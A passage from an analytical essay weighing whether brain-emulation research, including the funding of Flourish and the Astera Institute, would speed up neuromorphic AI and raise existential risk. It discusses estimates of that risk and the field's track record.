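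The memo estimates that the same $100 million would reduce existential risk by only three in a million, so even the day it treats as negligible could outweigh the benefit. Suppose that having AGI a year later would lower the risk by one percentage point, because people would be better prepared. Losing 0.8 days would then add about 21 in a million, seven times the benefit. Someone who accepts the estimates of the benefit and the lost time should therefore think the investment does net harm, unless they think an extra year would lower the risk by less than about 0.14 percentage points.

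An average of this kind is also a poor guide to a rare breakthrough. In one scenario in the memo, there is a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight and speeds AI up by five years. This would raise the 3% to 10% and the estimate to about two and a half days, still on the assumption that emulation research is no more likely per dollar than other relevant neuroscience to find the insight. If it were ten times as likely, the central estimate would be about eight days and the breakthrough estimate about 26.

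The essay attributes the poor record to neuroscience being hard and having made little progress, which left AI developers little to take from it. That is plausible, but it could explain any number of failures. It is more telling that AI companies have spent so little on looking. The memo estimates that the world spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research, against $2 billion to $4 billion on neuroscience that bears on computation. If brains were a rich source of ideas, companies would be missing an enormous opportunity, though they may be missing it because neuroscience takes too long to produce results.

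The record is good evidence that ordinary neuroscience rarely speeds up AI, but much weaker evidence about whether a project close to emulating a mammal would speed it up, because no project has come that close.

### Flourish and the search for a core algorithm

Investors have started to fund a more direct test of whether emulation research produces neuromorphic AI. Flourish, a company founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams, raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. According to SiliconANGLE, about a fifth came from Jeff Bezos, and the company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. One of its neuroscientists has said that it collects data to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

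Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes Flourish's business as energy-efficient AI, and the company says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information. SiliconANGLE also reports plans for a model that can learn continuously on consumer devices and a memory system that reduces the amount of training data needed. If Flourish found out how the cortex learns continuously, it would have the part of an emulation that the essay's author most fears, and it would not need to copy anyone's values.

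Flourish has shown that people will pay a great deal to look for the brain's algorithms, which supports the premise that AI developers would use whatever emulation research uncovered. But so far it has described only plans, and it has not shown that there is a core algorithm, that electron microscopy can reveal it, or that a model built on it would beat a language model. Flourish is also building its own neuroscience laboratory, which suggests that public research doesn't yet provide what it wants.

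The Astera Institute, a research organisation, is a similar case to Flourish. Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million over ten years to its neuroscience programme. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, announced over $1 billion over the next decade for a group that will look for brain-inspired designs for AGI. Astera says the principles its neuroscientists uncover "can guide the creation of AI world models", so it is linking neuroscience to AI deliberately. Astera's *Neuro-AI* presents the brain as proof that a more efficient path to intelligence exists.

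McCaleb describes the goal as "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". Byrnes worries about this kind of hope in general. He thinks many researchers who develop alternatives to language models sincerely believe they are making AI safer but are mostly just bringing AGI closer. He compares them to some environmentalists who sincerely opposed nuclear power.

Some supporters of emulation also see applying its findings elsewhere as a benefit. Schons describes emulations as a tool for studying the computational solutions that nature has found, "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". That could be very good for medicine and ordinary engineering, but it also describes the aim of neuromorphic AI.

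A successful product from Flourish would be weak evidence for coupling if its engineers could have reached the same design without a microscope. The evidence would be much stronger if the company found a learning rule in the cortex that nobody had thought of, and its model got worse when engineers replaced that rule with a standard one. Failure would be reassuring about Flourish's methods, but less reassuring about an emulation project that collected far more data.

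According to the essay, once somebody else has found the dangerous algorithms, an emulation project can't leak much that matters, so racing to finish one might be worth trying. The race would be hard to win, because a company with the algorithms would need only a reward function and enough computers, while the emulation team would still have to scan a person.
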